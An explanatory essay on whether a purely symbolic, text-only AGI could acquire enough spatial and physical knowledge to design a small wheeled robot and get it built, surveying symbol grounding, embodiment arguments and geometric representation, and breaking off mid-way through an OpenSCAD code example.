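# Whether a purely symbolic AGI could learn enough about the physical world to design and build robots

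## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could reason, and apply what it knows to new situations, about as well as people do. Such a machine would presumably be a program, which can run without eyes or hands. AI researchers have argued for decades over whether an AGI whose only contact with the world is through symbols (text, numbers, code) could learn enough about physical things to design a robot and get it built.

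For example, someone types a request for a small wheeled robot that can cross a kitchen floor, climb the ramp at the back door and stop before it hits the wall. The system can only read and write, and it learned from symbols alone, so it has never seen an image of a ramp. It can reply with part files, a shopping list, wiring instructions and control code, and it can ask questions and read the answers. It passes if the finished robot gets up the ramp. *Spatial competence* here means only the ability to predict and choose shapes, positions, fits and motions correctly, judged by results. Whether the system has any inner picture of a ramp is a separate question.

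### Three meanings of "purely symbolic"

The oldest meaning of "symbolic" is hand-written logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025) describes this kind of AI as working from formal rules and an explicit encoding of how concepts relate. One of the earliest big attempts was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote common-sense facts in a logical language (people love their children; seeing someone you love makes you smile) so that an inference engine could derive others (seeing your child would make you smile). Cyc now holds more than 25 million axioms. Neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting numerical weights, far surpassed this approach in the early 2010s, and current enthusiasm is for combining the two. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that Cyc's plan to turn common sense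 into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

Philosophers' arguments about symbols are mostly about this older kind of system. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave eight criteria for a symbol system in 1990, and Johnston and Williams examined which of them rule anything out in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem* (2009). The first seven describe tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules, based only on the tokens' shapes. Any general-purpose programming language meets those. The eighth is harder to meet because it requires every part of the system to be "semantically interpretable", meaning that someone could systematically assign each part a meaning. Cyc meets this criterion, but a neural network typically doesn't, because nobody can assign such a meaning to each unit in its middle layers.

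A language model fails it too, because it is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its insides are as hard to read as any other network's. But it is purely symbolic in a second, more interesting sense if its training data, inputs and outputs are all discrete symbols and it has no camera, touch or motors of its own. This report uses *purely symbolic system* in that second sense, which restricts what the system takes in and puts out but leaves open how it stores what it knows. The clearest case is a *text-only model*, which learns from text and code without images, video or robot data. A *multimodal model* also learns from images or other sensory data, as the leading models of 2026 do, so its success with a robot proves little about what can be learned from symbols alone.

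On the third meaning, anything a digital computer handles is a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* points out that the 0s and 1s from a robot's sensors would then count. It quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who observed that if symbols and signals are the same thing, the sufficiency of symbols is "a given, unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Even a humanoid robot with two cameras and ten fingers would be purely symbolic, which makes the question trivial. An argument that succeeds only by shifting to this meaning leaves the question unanswered for the other meanings.

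Johnston and Williams turned these shades of meaning into six nested classes of system, each containing the one before. In the narrowest, every single symbol has one fixed meaning. Ordinary databases belong there and so, a little surprisingly, does the control software of industrial robots, where each variable is a joint position or a sensor reading. The next class lets meaning depend on context, and Cyc falls into it. After that come *iconic* representations, such as images and 3D models, whose pieces may mean nothing singly but which resemble their subject as a whole. Johnston and Williams gave "resemble" an exact sense:

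$$|\,rdist(i_1, i_2) - sdist(m(i_1), m(i_2))\,| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ maps a representation to the thing it stands for, $rdist$ is the distance between two representations, $sdist$ is the difference between the two things, and $\varepsilon$ is an error limit. In plain terms, a small change in the representation corresponds to a small change in the thing.

A *CAD program* shows why this class is relevant to robots. A CAD (computer-aided design) program is code that defines an exact three-dimensional part when it runs. Changing a hole's diameter from 3.0 to 3.1 in the code widens the hole in the resulting model by a tenth of a millimetre. So a system that outputs only text can still produce, and perhaps reason with, something iconic. Harnad complained about the second class and proposed a remedy in the third.

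The remaining classes gradually relax the requirement for meaning until they include everything a computer can run. The last class also includes systems that use the physical environment as part of their reasoning, for instance by building prototypes. Johnston and Williams suspected, but had not proved, that each class can solve problems the one below it can't. They suspected this of the last class because no agent inside the universe may be able to describe it in enough detail for a computer to work out every answer.

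### What a robot builder has to know

The kitchen robot is about as simple as robots get. It has a flat chassis, two driven wheels, a free-rolling caster, a battery, a distance sensor and a small controller board. Designing and building it still requires several kinds of knowledge.

Shapes and fits come first, because the parts have to go together. A wheel whose hole exactly matches the motor shaft may not go on, and a hole a few tenths of a millimetre too wide lets the wheel wobble. The battery must not overlap the motor. *How Should Robots Think about Space?*, an essay on everyday spatial reasoning, treats such reasoning as a core competency in its own right and weighs ordinary Euclidean geometry against keeping several different descriptions of space at once.

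The design also involves forces and motion. Suppose the robot weighs 1 kilogram, the ramp slopes at 10 degrees and the wheels have a radius of 3 centimetres. Gravity pulls the robot back down the ramp with a force of $mg\sin\theta$, about 1.7 newtons, so the two motors together must supply a torque of at least 0.05 newton-metres to hold it still. If the driven wheels carry 70% of the weight, the tyres also need a friction coefficient of roughly 0.25 or they will spin. Both a program and a person with a mechanics textbook can do these calculations.

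Whether *these* tyres reach 0.25 on *that* painted ramp is another kind of fact. It belongs with the properties of materials and parts, such as how far a printed chassis bends under the battery, how much a cheap gearbox rattles, and how far the battery's voltage drops when both motors start together. Some of these numbers are in data sheets, while others have never been written down because they concern one particular object.

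The order of assembly is easy to overlook. A design can be geometrically perfect and still be impossible to assemble. For example, a nut that sits behind the motor has to go in before the motor.

The last step is diagnosis. If the finished robot veers left, the left motor may be weaker, the left tyre may be slipping, or a wheel may have come loose on its shaft. A good builder swaps the two motors. If the robot then veers right, the motor was the cause. A system that can only read and write would have to think of the swap, get someone to do it, and interpret a vague reply like "it still goes a bit funny".

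Reasoning about facts like these is a separate task from acquiring them. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system, reported in Scientific American, that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network picks out the objects in an image, and a symbolic algorithm then reasons about how they relate. According to Mao, a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth of that, and with a hundredth it still gets 92%. Symbolic reasoning greatly reduced the number of examples needed, but the system still got the objects' positions from an image.

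### Designing, directing and building

"Design and build" covers three activities that make very different demands. *Designing* the kitchen robot means producing CAD programs, a parts list, a circuit and control code, all of which are strings of symbols. *Directing* means getting other people or machines to make the robot by placing orders, writing instructions, asking for measurements and responding when the wheel doesn't fit. This is also done through text, but the text has to work in a real workshop. *Building* the robot with its own actuators is impossible for a purely symbolic system, which by definition has none.

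The boundary of this definition isn't sharp. Johnston and Williams note in a footnote that a computer can be connected to the world simply by reserving part of its memory, so that symbols written there drive motors and sensor readings come back as more symbols. A sensor reading and a reading typed in by a human could reach the system as identical characters. The distinction therefore depends on what equipment the system has of its own and how it was trained. A system that emails a machine shop and reads the reply is still purely symbolic, but one with a live camera feed isn't. Some readers will reasonably find this arbitrary, but it preserves the interesting case, in which a system *bootstraps*, meaning that it starts with symbols alone and obtains the missing physical knowledge by deduction, reading, simulation, or asking others to measure and build.

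### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The classic case for symbolic AI is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), in which Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols and processes. The symbols are physical patterns arranged into larger structures called expressions, and the processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

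Their hypothesis is that every such machine has "the necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" they meant action of human scope, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

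This is a claim about architecture, so it goes beyond the familiar argument that a universal computer can run any computation someone can specify. Newell and Simon presented it as an empirical generalisation that could be false. They supported it with programs that performed intelligent tasks and with symbolic models of human problem solving.

The hypothesis concerns how an intelligent machine works inside, so it does not amount to a "yes" to the robot question. A physical symbol system may have any number of cameras, and Newell and Simon's own list of progress included programs for interpreting visual scenes and for hand-eye coordination. The phrase "can be organised further" also leaves open where the knowledge for that organising comes from, which is most of what is at issue here.

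Their account of designation helps the symbolic side more than it first appears to. If a system writes "make the hole 3.1 millimetres" to a machinist and the hole changes, its words have affected the object, which on a literal reading is enough for designation. *Grounding* is stricter, because it requires a connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for that does not run only through other symbols. Harnad compared a system without grounding to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, going from one unknown word to the next. Johnston and Williams preferred the testable question of whether a purely symbolic system could work out, without being given the answer, which letter an upside-down M resembles.

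In the same lecture, Newell and Simon say that to state a problem is to give a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. In chess the test is checkmate, which a program can check on the computer. The kitchen robot has to be tested on a physical ramp. A *physics simulator*, a program that computes how described bodies move and collide given numbers such as mass and friction, allows a version of that test to be run on the computer. The difference between what the simulator predicts and what the built machine does is the *sim-to-real gap*, and its size depends partly on how accurate those numbers were.

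### Three views and four questions

In his essay *Post-Embodied AI* (2004), Ben Goertzel accepted that software could in principle be generally intelligent and asked whether it would still need a robot body to become so. People debated this through the 2000s on the AGI mailing list, an email forum for researchers and enthusiasts. In 2008, for example, Mike Tintner objected to the AI researcher Stephen Reed's plans, arguing that people start learning language from simple action sentences like "John sit", not by reading Wikipedia.

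There are three main views on this question. The *insufficiency view* is that a purely symbolic system cannot acquire the spatial competence that construction needs. The Gradient's *AGI is Not Multimodal* goes further than most, arguing that even adding images and sound to a model is patchwork, and that interaction with an environment has to come first. The *encoding view* is that sufficiently general symbols can encode spatial structure, so a purely symbolic system could learn everything essential. Rapaport (2007) defends a related view about language, arguing that a computer could come to understand it by manipulating symbols, as the deafblind writer Helen Keller did, although Keller also had a sense of touch. The *measurement view* is that symbols can represent everything a robot builder must know, but someone has to measure some of it in the world first.

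These views partly talk past each other, because the original question bundles together four that can have different answers:

1. Can symbols represent space, or does a robot builder need some fact about shape or motion that no string of characters could carry?
2. Can a system learn that knowledge from text? A fact might be perfectly expressible and still be missing from everything anyone has written.
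3. What must someone measure, because neither reading nor deduction will supply it?
4. Who does the physical work, and how much skill do they quietly contribute?

Someone who holds the insufficiency view has to answer "no" to the first or second question. Supporters of the encoding view have to answer "yes" to both, and they tend to treat the other two as logistics. Supporters of the measurement view agree with them about representation, but their case depends entirely on the third question.

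## The case that symbols are not enough

People who think symbols are not enough have different reasons. Some of their arguments are about what words mean, and others are about what it takes to do a physical task, such as pushing a wheel onto a shaft. An argument about meaning could be sound and the kitchen robot could still get up the ramp. So it helps to ask, for each argument, what a purely symbolic system would be unable to do if the argument were right.

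### Words for movement

In April 2008 Mike Tintner told the AGI mailing list that an AGI whose only knowledge was mined from text would never work. His argument starts from ordinary verbs such as "reach", "push" and "handle". Children learn hundreds of them early, and instruction manuals for almost any activity rely on them. But each verb covers a vast range of movements. Reaching for a light bulb takes a different arm angle from reaching for a shoelace, and the hand takes different shapes to handle a pin, an orange or a lump of mud. Anyone following an instruction has to choose one of these movements fairly precisely. Tintner thought no symbolic process could do this in practice. He argued that people do it by imagining the movement, and that an AGI would need some equivalent.

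Bergen and Feldman defend a related scholarly view. They treat a concept as the meaning of a word or phrase, take words like "red" and "grasp" to have embodied meanings, and discuss how people build new concepts from ones they already have.

Tintner was right that labelling every movement is hopeless. A human arm can move in about seven independent ways, and if each had only 100 positions there would be $100^7$ postures, or a hundred trillion. This is also a problem for the people Goertzel calls the "knowledge encoding" group in *Post-Embodied AI*, who would write down all the common-sense facts that people learn through their bodies and give the list to a machine. An industrial robot's software calculates movements instead of looking them up. Given the coordinates of the light bulb, it finds joint angles that put the gripper there, which roboticists call inverse kinematics. Tintner had considered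 formulas and dismissed them as absurd, partly because he thought people clearly don't work that way. John Rose was less sure, and suggested on the same mailing list, in *How Steve can be creative* (2012), that people with no mathematical training carry out advanced mathematics without knowing it.

It's also unclear what kind of imagining Tintner required. In the thread *Why Symbolic Representation P.S* (2008), another member asked him for evidence that meanings need images rather than some other kind of sense or model. Tintner replied that he meant forms of simulation, usually unconscious, and quoted the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. For Barsalou, simulation is the re-enactment of perceptual, motor and introspective states from past experience, such as how a chair looks and how it feels to sit in it. If "simulation" just means working out where things would go, a physics simulator already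 does that. If it means replaying remembered sensations, a purely symbolic system can't do it, but Tintner would still need to explain why only remembered sensations could produce the right joint angles.

Psychology doesn't obviously show that understanding language requires simulating what it describes. A standard piece of evidence for simulation is the *action compatibility effect*, in which people who have just read about moving something away from themselves tend to respond faster when the response is also a movement away. Weiskopf argues in *Understanding is not simulating* (2020) that traditional accounts of language comprehension can accommodate this effect as well as embodied ones can, and that some brain-imaging and neuropsychological results seem to favour the traditional accounts. Even if every human reader does simulate, a machine might get the same answer another way.

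I think of what survives as a point about missing data.

The word "reach" doesn't specify the movement, so whoever carries out the instruction has to know where things are. If the system tells a person to push the wheel onto the shaft, the person supplies that knowledge. But to write control code for a robot arm, the system itself needs the coordinates, and no text on the internet gives the position of that particular shaft.

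### A dictionary with no way in

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considers trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Learning it as a second language would be very hard, but codebreakers manage something similar because they already have a first language and know a lot about what people write about. Harnad considers learning it as a *first* language impossible, and he thinks this case is closer to the situation of a purely symbolic model of the mind. He adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature, including every computer program, would make no difference.

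Harnad's remedy starts with two abilities. *Discriminating* means judging whether two things are the same and how much they differ, which requires only internal copies of what reaches the senses. *Identifying* means giving a whole category one name, which requires detectors for the features that separate, say, horses from mules. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these detectors. Once detectors connect "horse" and "stripes" to the world, those words can be combined to give new words meaning. A person who knows both words and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise the first zebra they meet.

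That raises the question of how many words need direct contact with the world. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, with Harnad among them, tried to count. They treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Let $V$ be all the words in the dictionary and $U$ the words a reader already understands. A word is *definable* from $U$ if every word in its definition either belongs to $U$ or is itself definable from $U$. Then $U$ is a *grounding set* if

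$$Def(U) \cup U = V$$

where $Def(U)$ contains all the words definable from $U$. In other words, a reader who starts with $U$ can learn everything else by looking it up in the right order.

Circular definitions make this difficult. Suppose a dictionary defines "rod" as a thin straight bar and "bar" as a long rigid rod. A reader who knows neither word is stuck, but one who learns either word by handling a rod can learn the other from its definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé et al., 2008) proves that the grounding sets are exactly the sets containing at least one word from every such loop. Finding the smallest grounding set is computationally hard in general, but fairly manageable for real dictionaries. In the table, the *kernel* is what remains after repeatedly removing words that define no others.

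| Dictionary | Words (first meaning only) | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

So about one word in seventy would be enough. Each dictionary has a huge number of equally small grounding sets, so no single list of words is special. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced only sets close to the minimum size.

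These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored word order and kept only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) attributes this shortcut to the difficulty of programming a computer to work out which meaning of a word a definition uses. If a dictionary lists the edible nut first, the analysis omits the nut that holds the motor on. They also left out function words, and their examples include "off". Small words like that express much of the geometry a robot builder needs. A definition good enough for conversation may also be useless in a workshop, since knowing that a caster is a small swivelling wheel isn't enough to choose which one to buy.

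The result also gives some support to the opposing case. Harnad objects that a text-only model has none of these words directly grounded. But if his account is right, nearly the whole vocabulary needs no direct contact with the world, only a connection to words that have it. In *Vector Grounding?* he calls the communicative power that language gets from this indirect grounding immense, possibly omnipotent, but he denies that every word can be grounded indirectly.

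### Meaning or competence

Harnad describes symbol grounding as mainly a problem about meaning. He wrote in another footnote that, strictly speaking, it is a problem only for modelling minds. AI researchers who can get all the performance they want from ungrounded symbols have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

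His later writing keeps to this division. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A machine passes T2 if it is indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and T3 if it is also indistinguishable in what it can do with objects. Harnad tells GPT-4 that it has the "doing" side of understanding "to an astounding extent", and admits that its abilities surprised him. Reto Gubelmann argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad replies that understanding is a matter of robotic capacity and has nothing to do with how well a tool functions. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025) gives the shortest version of his view, that understanding can come only from the bottom up, through senses and movement.

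The kitchen robot's designer is a tool in this sense. A system could have "left" and "right" consistently swapped, taking "left" to mean the right side, and nothing it wrote would reveal the mistake. If it told someone to mount the weaker motor on the left, the person would mount it on the left, because they know which side that is. The robot would come out fine even though the system's grounding is defective.

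Other replies challenge Harnad on meaning itself. The LessWrong essay *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* argues that patterns among symbols are evidence about what the symbols stand for. Suppose an agent uses the words "gavagai" and "snark", and an observer suspects that "snark" means fur and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. If the agent expects snark whenever there is gavagai, "gavagai" probably means rabbit. If it expects no snark, the meal is more likely. This inference works, but the observer already had two candidate meanings in mind, much as Harnad's codebreakers do. David Chalmers goes further and argues that a being with no senses could still think.

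Bringsjord objects to Harnad's sharp distinction between symbols and neural networks, arguing that a discrete mathematical description can match any analog computation as precisely as anyone likes. Harnad usually answers such arguments by saying that a simulated waterfall is never wet. That is true, but a designer needs to know how much water will come over the edge, and a simulation may be enough to predict that.

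In discussing the symbol grounding problem, Harnad predicted that ungrounded systems would seem intelligent for a while and then make mistakes no person would make, such as failing to "know" that a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could patch each mistake, but he thought there would always be another. If he is right, a purely symbolic system should produce mostly sensible robot designs with occasional absurd flaws, perhaps a battery that nobody can reach once the chassis is closed. Experiments can test this prediction because it is about the system's competence.

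### The octopus and the catapult

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, presents the grounding problem as a story about competence. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's reply to almost anything. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

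The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's attempt turned out. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't build the catapult or predict what would happen if it did. A might accept "Cool idea, great job!" as a reply, but only because A would read meaning into it. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus can't give any that is useful.

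The story rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, which pairs expressions $E$ with the communicative intents $I$ that people use them to convey. Those intents are usually about something outside language. A system that learns from text alone is given only the expressions, so on this account it cannot learn the pairing.

The story's prediction about behaviour has proved wrong. Language models now answer such requests fluently, including models that learned from text alone, like the original ChatGPT. They suggest a frame, a throwing arm and a way to store energy, and they can say what to change if the coconut falls short. Defenders of the argument have two good answers. First, the octopus had read only the chat of two islanders, whereas language models have read an enormous amount about real catapults, so the request is not new to them. (In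 *Vector Grounding?* Harnad describes ChatGPT as a "statistical parrot" with a bellyful of other people's words.) Second, fluent advice proves little when the reader interprets it, as A did with the octopus's praise.

The first answer considerably weakens the case, because it implies that the octopus fails partly from having read too little, and a purely symbolic AGI could read everything. Suppose A wants to throw a 1.5-kilogram coconut 20 metres. Without air resistance, a launch at 45 degrees needs a speed of $\sqrt{gR}$, about 14 metres per second, and therefore about 147 joules of energy. An octopus with a mechanics textbook could work that out without ever having seen a coconut, but it couldn't work out how much energy A's particular branch stores before it snaps.

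The second answer is harder to dismiss, because a reply can sound right to someone who doesn't intend to build anything. The only way to test the reply is to build the catapult and see where the coconut lands. Even then, the builder may fix bad advice without noticing, so some of the credit would belong to the builder.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AI had started with the wrong problems. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he proposed the *physical grounding hypothesis*, that an intelligent system must have representations grounded in the physical world through real sensors and motors. He argued partly from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and survive in a changing environment, and then comparatively little time to produce language and expert knowledge, so moving and surviving are probably the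 hard part.

The rest of the case came from building robots. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses it often enough can do without most of the stored descriptions that symbolic AI relied on. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground without a central model of the terrain. Another of his robots, Herbert, roamed offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collected soda cans.

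AI's abilities are lopsided in the way Brooks's evolutionary argument suggests. GPT-4 did very well on American law exams, as Tan and Jaiswal point out in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023), while everyday physical tasks that billions of people do easily are hard for machines. But this also counts against the hypothesis as Brooks stated it. If physical skill had to come first, a program with no physical skill shouldn't have passed the exams. Even if evolution had to build reasoning on top of physical skill, engineers may not have to.

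More recently, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that companies training humanoid robots on videos of people at work are leaving out touch, which human dexterity depends on. He thinks that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers had already found good ways to capture and prepare the data, and that nobody has done this for touch. A system that learns only from text is even worse off, because it lacks the videos too.

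But all of this is about the machine that acts, and the kitchen robot has wheels and a distance sensor no matter who designed it. A designer without senses can still take Brooks's advice. It can write code that raises the power until the robot moves and cuts it when the wall is 10 centimetres away, so it doesn't have to calculate in advance how much power the ramp requires. The robot's sensing then makes up for some of the designer's ignorance, but the motor still has to be strong enough and the wheel has to fit before the code can work.

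### Problems that start in the physical world

Benjamin Spiegel, a PhD candidate at Brown University, argues in The Gradient that a true AGI has to solve problems like repairing a car or untying a knot, and that symbols cannot fully represent many of them. He points out that people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, because the game consists of symbols, but cannot sweep a floor that way. Some models can work out an Othello board from a list of moves, but Spiegel sees no reason to think that a program could therefore work out the physical world from descriptions of it.

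The comparison confuses carrying out a physical task with planning it. Pen and paper can't sweep a floor, but neither can a person who understands sweeping perfectly and has no broom. For a designer, the question is whether someone could plan the sweeping on paper, or design a machine that sweeps. Spiegel says this takes a conception of the world that goes beyond what people can say about it, though he leaves its form open. It might be a formal model of the world, or a value function, which scores how promising each situation is. A computer can store either one as numbers, so the disagreement is about whether text contains enough information to produce the right numbers.

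Tan and Jaiswal give a reason to doubt that symbols are enough. A phrase like "a person smiling" is one interpretation of a scene, with assumptions built in. A more factual version (the corners of the mouth turn up by so many degrees) soon becomes unwieldy and is still incomplete. They also note that a planner can't find a feasible path without considering things like overhead clearance and how much weight the floor can take.

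Computers routinely handle files of ten thousand coordinates that a person would find unwieldy, and architects already write down clearance and floor loading as numbers. Incompleteness is a more serious worry, because every description leaves something out and the omission may matter. Photographs leave things out too, and a design only needs the details that affect whether it works. But it is sometimes hard to know in advance which details those are, especially when they depend on the unwritten skill of the person doing the assembly.

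Spiegel's other argument is about how language models appear to understand. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A system that has never perceived either could reject it by learning a special grammar rule that lets apples be in fridges but not the reverse. It would need such a rule for every sensible combination. Spiegel concedes that a huge body of text would make this possible, but he doubts that it would amount to understanding. He also says that training a model to predict the next word favours whatever is easiest to learn, which is rarely a model of the world.

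In this example, though, the model of the world may well be the easier one. With 10,000 kinds of object, a separate rule for what fits inside what would be needed for each of almost 100 million ordered pairs. Storing a rough size for each object takes only 10,000 numbers and gives the right answer for most pairs, including ones nobody has written about. Training a network with limited capacity to predict a lot of text may therefore favor learning the sizes. Whether real networks do so is an empirical question, and Spiegel may be right that many don't, but his argument doesn't show that they can't.

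### Diagrams and the limits of qualitative words

Some older work supports the intuition that sentences are a poor medium for thinking about space. In *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) connected the old puzzle of intuition in reasoning with *analogical* representations, such as maps, in which relations between the parts correspond to relations in what is represented. Someone can find a route on a map without deducing anything from axioms.

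Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon explained part of the advantage in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if any inference that is quick and easy to make from one is just as quick and easy to make from the other. A diagram of ropes and pulleys and a list of sentences about them can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent. To trace the forces using the list, a solver has to keep searching for the next sentence that mentions the same rope. In the diagram, the next thing the solver needs is usually right beside the last one.

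If the kitchen robot has 40 parts, a designer working from a plain list has to check 780 pairs to be sure that no two parts overlap, while a drawing makes most of those pairs obviously irrelevant. Simon had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Allen Newell, and he was not abandoning it. Larkin and Simon defined a diagram as a data structure that indexes information by its location in a plane, and a program can have such a structure. Collision-checking software uses the same method when it sorts parts by position and compares only neighbours. Their result is therefore a good reason not to make a system reason about space entirely in sentences, but a system that reads and writes code can still use diagrams.

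Kenneth Forbus, Paul Nielsen and Boi Faltings made a stronger claim, which they called the *poverty conjecture*. They worked on qualitative reasoning, in which a program uses descriptions like "increasing" or "above" in place of exact numbers. This works well for many physical quantities. If a tank is filling and the water is below the rim, a program can predict that it may overflow without knowing the volume. But they conjectured that no purely qualitative vocabulary is good enough for spatial reasoning in general.

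One of their reasons is that ordering gets much less informative as dimensions are added. On a line, if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C. In two or three dimensions, objects also have shapes and orientations, and comparisons can rarely be combined this way. Another reason is that people also seem to need more than words, and use a sketch or a model when a spatial problem gets hard. The description "both are round, both have teeth, and they touch" fits two gears on the kitchen robot whether they turn smoothly or jam. Adding "the teeth are about the same size" doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a small mismatch is enough to jam the gears.

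This is only a conjecture, but it's plausible, and it's a real problem for anyone hoping to design machines from ordinary prose, which is mostly qualitative. An AGI that knew only that wheels should fit snugly on their shafts would have to guess the diameter of the hole.

Forbus and his colleagues proposed a way for computers to reason about space. The computer keeps a *metric diagram*, which contains numerical geometry, and derives from it a *place vocabulary*, a set of qualitative regions suited to the particular problem. They used this approach to analyse how the parts of a mechanical clock move and push against each other. The conjecture does not apply to numerical descriptions, and numbers are symbols too. A system that writes "shaft 3.0 mm, hole 3.1 mm" can find the gap by subtraction.

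## The case that symbols can encode space

Supporters of the encoding view hold that a finite string of symbols can express any fact about shape, position or motion that a robot builder needs, as precisely as the job requires, and that a program can then work out what follows. For example, a program can find the clearance between a shaft and a hole by subtracting the shaft's diameter from the hole's, and supporters think the rest of spatial reasoning is the same kind of calculation. Engineers have worked this way for decades, so much of the case draws on ordinary engineering.

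### Positions and rotations

Suppose one corner of the kitchen is the origin, with x running along one wall and y along the other. The midpoint of the robot's axle is at (1.00, 2.00) metres, and the robot faces 30 degrees anticlockwise from the x direction. Its distance sensor sits 8 centimetres ahead of that midpoint and 2 centimetres to the left. To find the sensor's place in the kitchen, a program rotates its position on the robot, $p$, and adds the robot's own position, $t$:

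$$q = R(\theta)\,p + t, \qquad R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensor is at (1.059, 2.057). If it detects a wall 40 centimetres straight ahead, the same formula with $p = (0.48, 0.02)$ gives the detected point's position as (1.406, 2.257).

In three dimensions the rotation matrix has nine numbers, and programmers usually combine the rotation and the shift in a single 4×4 matrix. Multiplying the matrices that relate wheel to axle, axle to chassis, and chassis to floor gives the wheel's position and orientation relative to the floor. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged and has determinant +1. A matrix that preserves distances but has determinant −1 produces a mirror image, turning a left glove into a right one.

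Coordinates can't distinguish a shape from its mirror image unless the reader knows which way the axes point. A left-handed screw and its right-handed twin have exactly the same internal distances, so the same list of coordinates could describe either one. Martin Gardner used the name "Ozma problem" for the difficulty of explaining left and right to a distant listener with no shared object to point to. The problem can be solved, but the listener has to do an experiment in nuclear physics. A robot designer can ignore it in practice, because CAD formats fix the axes by convention and the machine that reads the file follows that convention.

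In *How Should Robots Think about Space?*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, concludes that programmers should give robots ordinary three-dimensional Euclidean geometry as their theory of space. It is accurate to within measurement error from about 0.2 millimetres to 20,000 kilometres, which covers nearly everything people handle. Coordinates also handle rotation better than an image does, because a rigid object keeps its shape as it turns. Davis points out that if a program repeatedly rotates a picture of a thin bar pixel by pixel, the bar may split or fatten into a circle, depending on the method.

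Davis answers the objection that space is continuous and symbols are discrete by noting that a program's numbers approximate real numbers, and that programmers judge them by how close they come. The product $(\sqrt{153}+\sqrt{147})(\sqrt{153}-\sqrt{147})$ is exactly 6, and Matlab's answer is off by about $10^{-14}$. At a distance of 1 metre, adjacent double-precision numbers are about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ metres apart, hundreds of thousands of times less than the width of an atom. In *Images Vs. Symbols*, a 1996 thread from Harnad's seminar archive, one commenter concedes that a description in symbols can match an analog picture to whatever precision is wanted.

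### When a description fixes one solid

A part has an inside, so it is more than a set of points with coordinates. In 1980 the engineer Aristides Requicha worked out what a symbolic description must do to represent a solid object. He first defined a solid as a bounded region of space that includes its own surface, has no loose faces or edges without thickness, and has a boundary that finitely many well-behaved formulas can describe.

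A description is *valid* if at least one solid matches it, and *unambiguous* if at most one does. A description with both properties matches exactly one solid. Requicha also considered *uniqueness*, meaning that each solid has only one description. Most practical schemes lack uniqueness, which does little harm except to make it harder to tell whether two files describe the same part.

It is easy to write an ambiguous description of a shape by accident. For example, if the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (2, 1) are the corners of a flat plate, listed in no particular order, four different plates fit. The fifth point could be the tip of a notch cut in from the bottom, right, top or left side, leaving an area of 14, 12, 10 or 12 respectively. If the list gives the corners in order around the edge, only one plate fits. Early drafting programs had the same problem in three dimensions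 when they stored only an object's edges. A small cube drawn inside a large one, with matching corners joined, could be a block with a tunnel running in any of three directions.

One scheme that avoids this builds solids out of simple shapes by adding and subtracting them. Here is an L-shaped bracket with a bolt hole, as a program for the free CAD software OpenSCAD, with lengths in millimetres:

```
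$fn = 96;                      // sides used to draw a circle
difference() {
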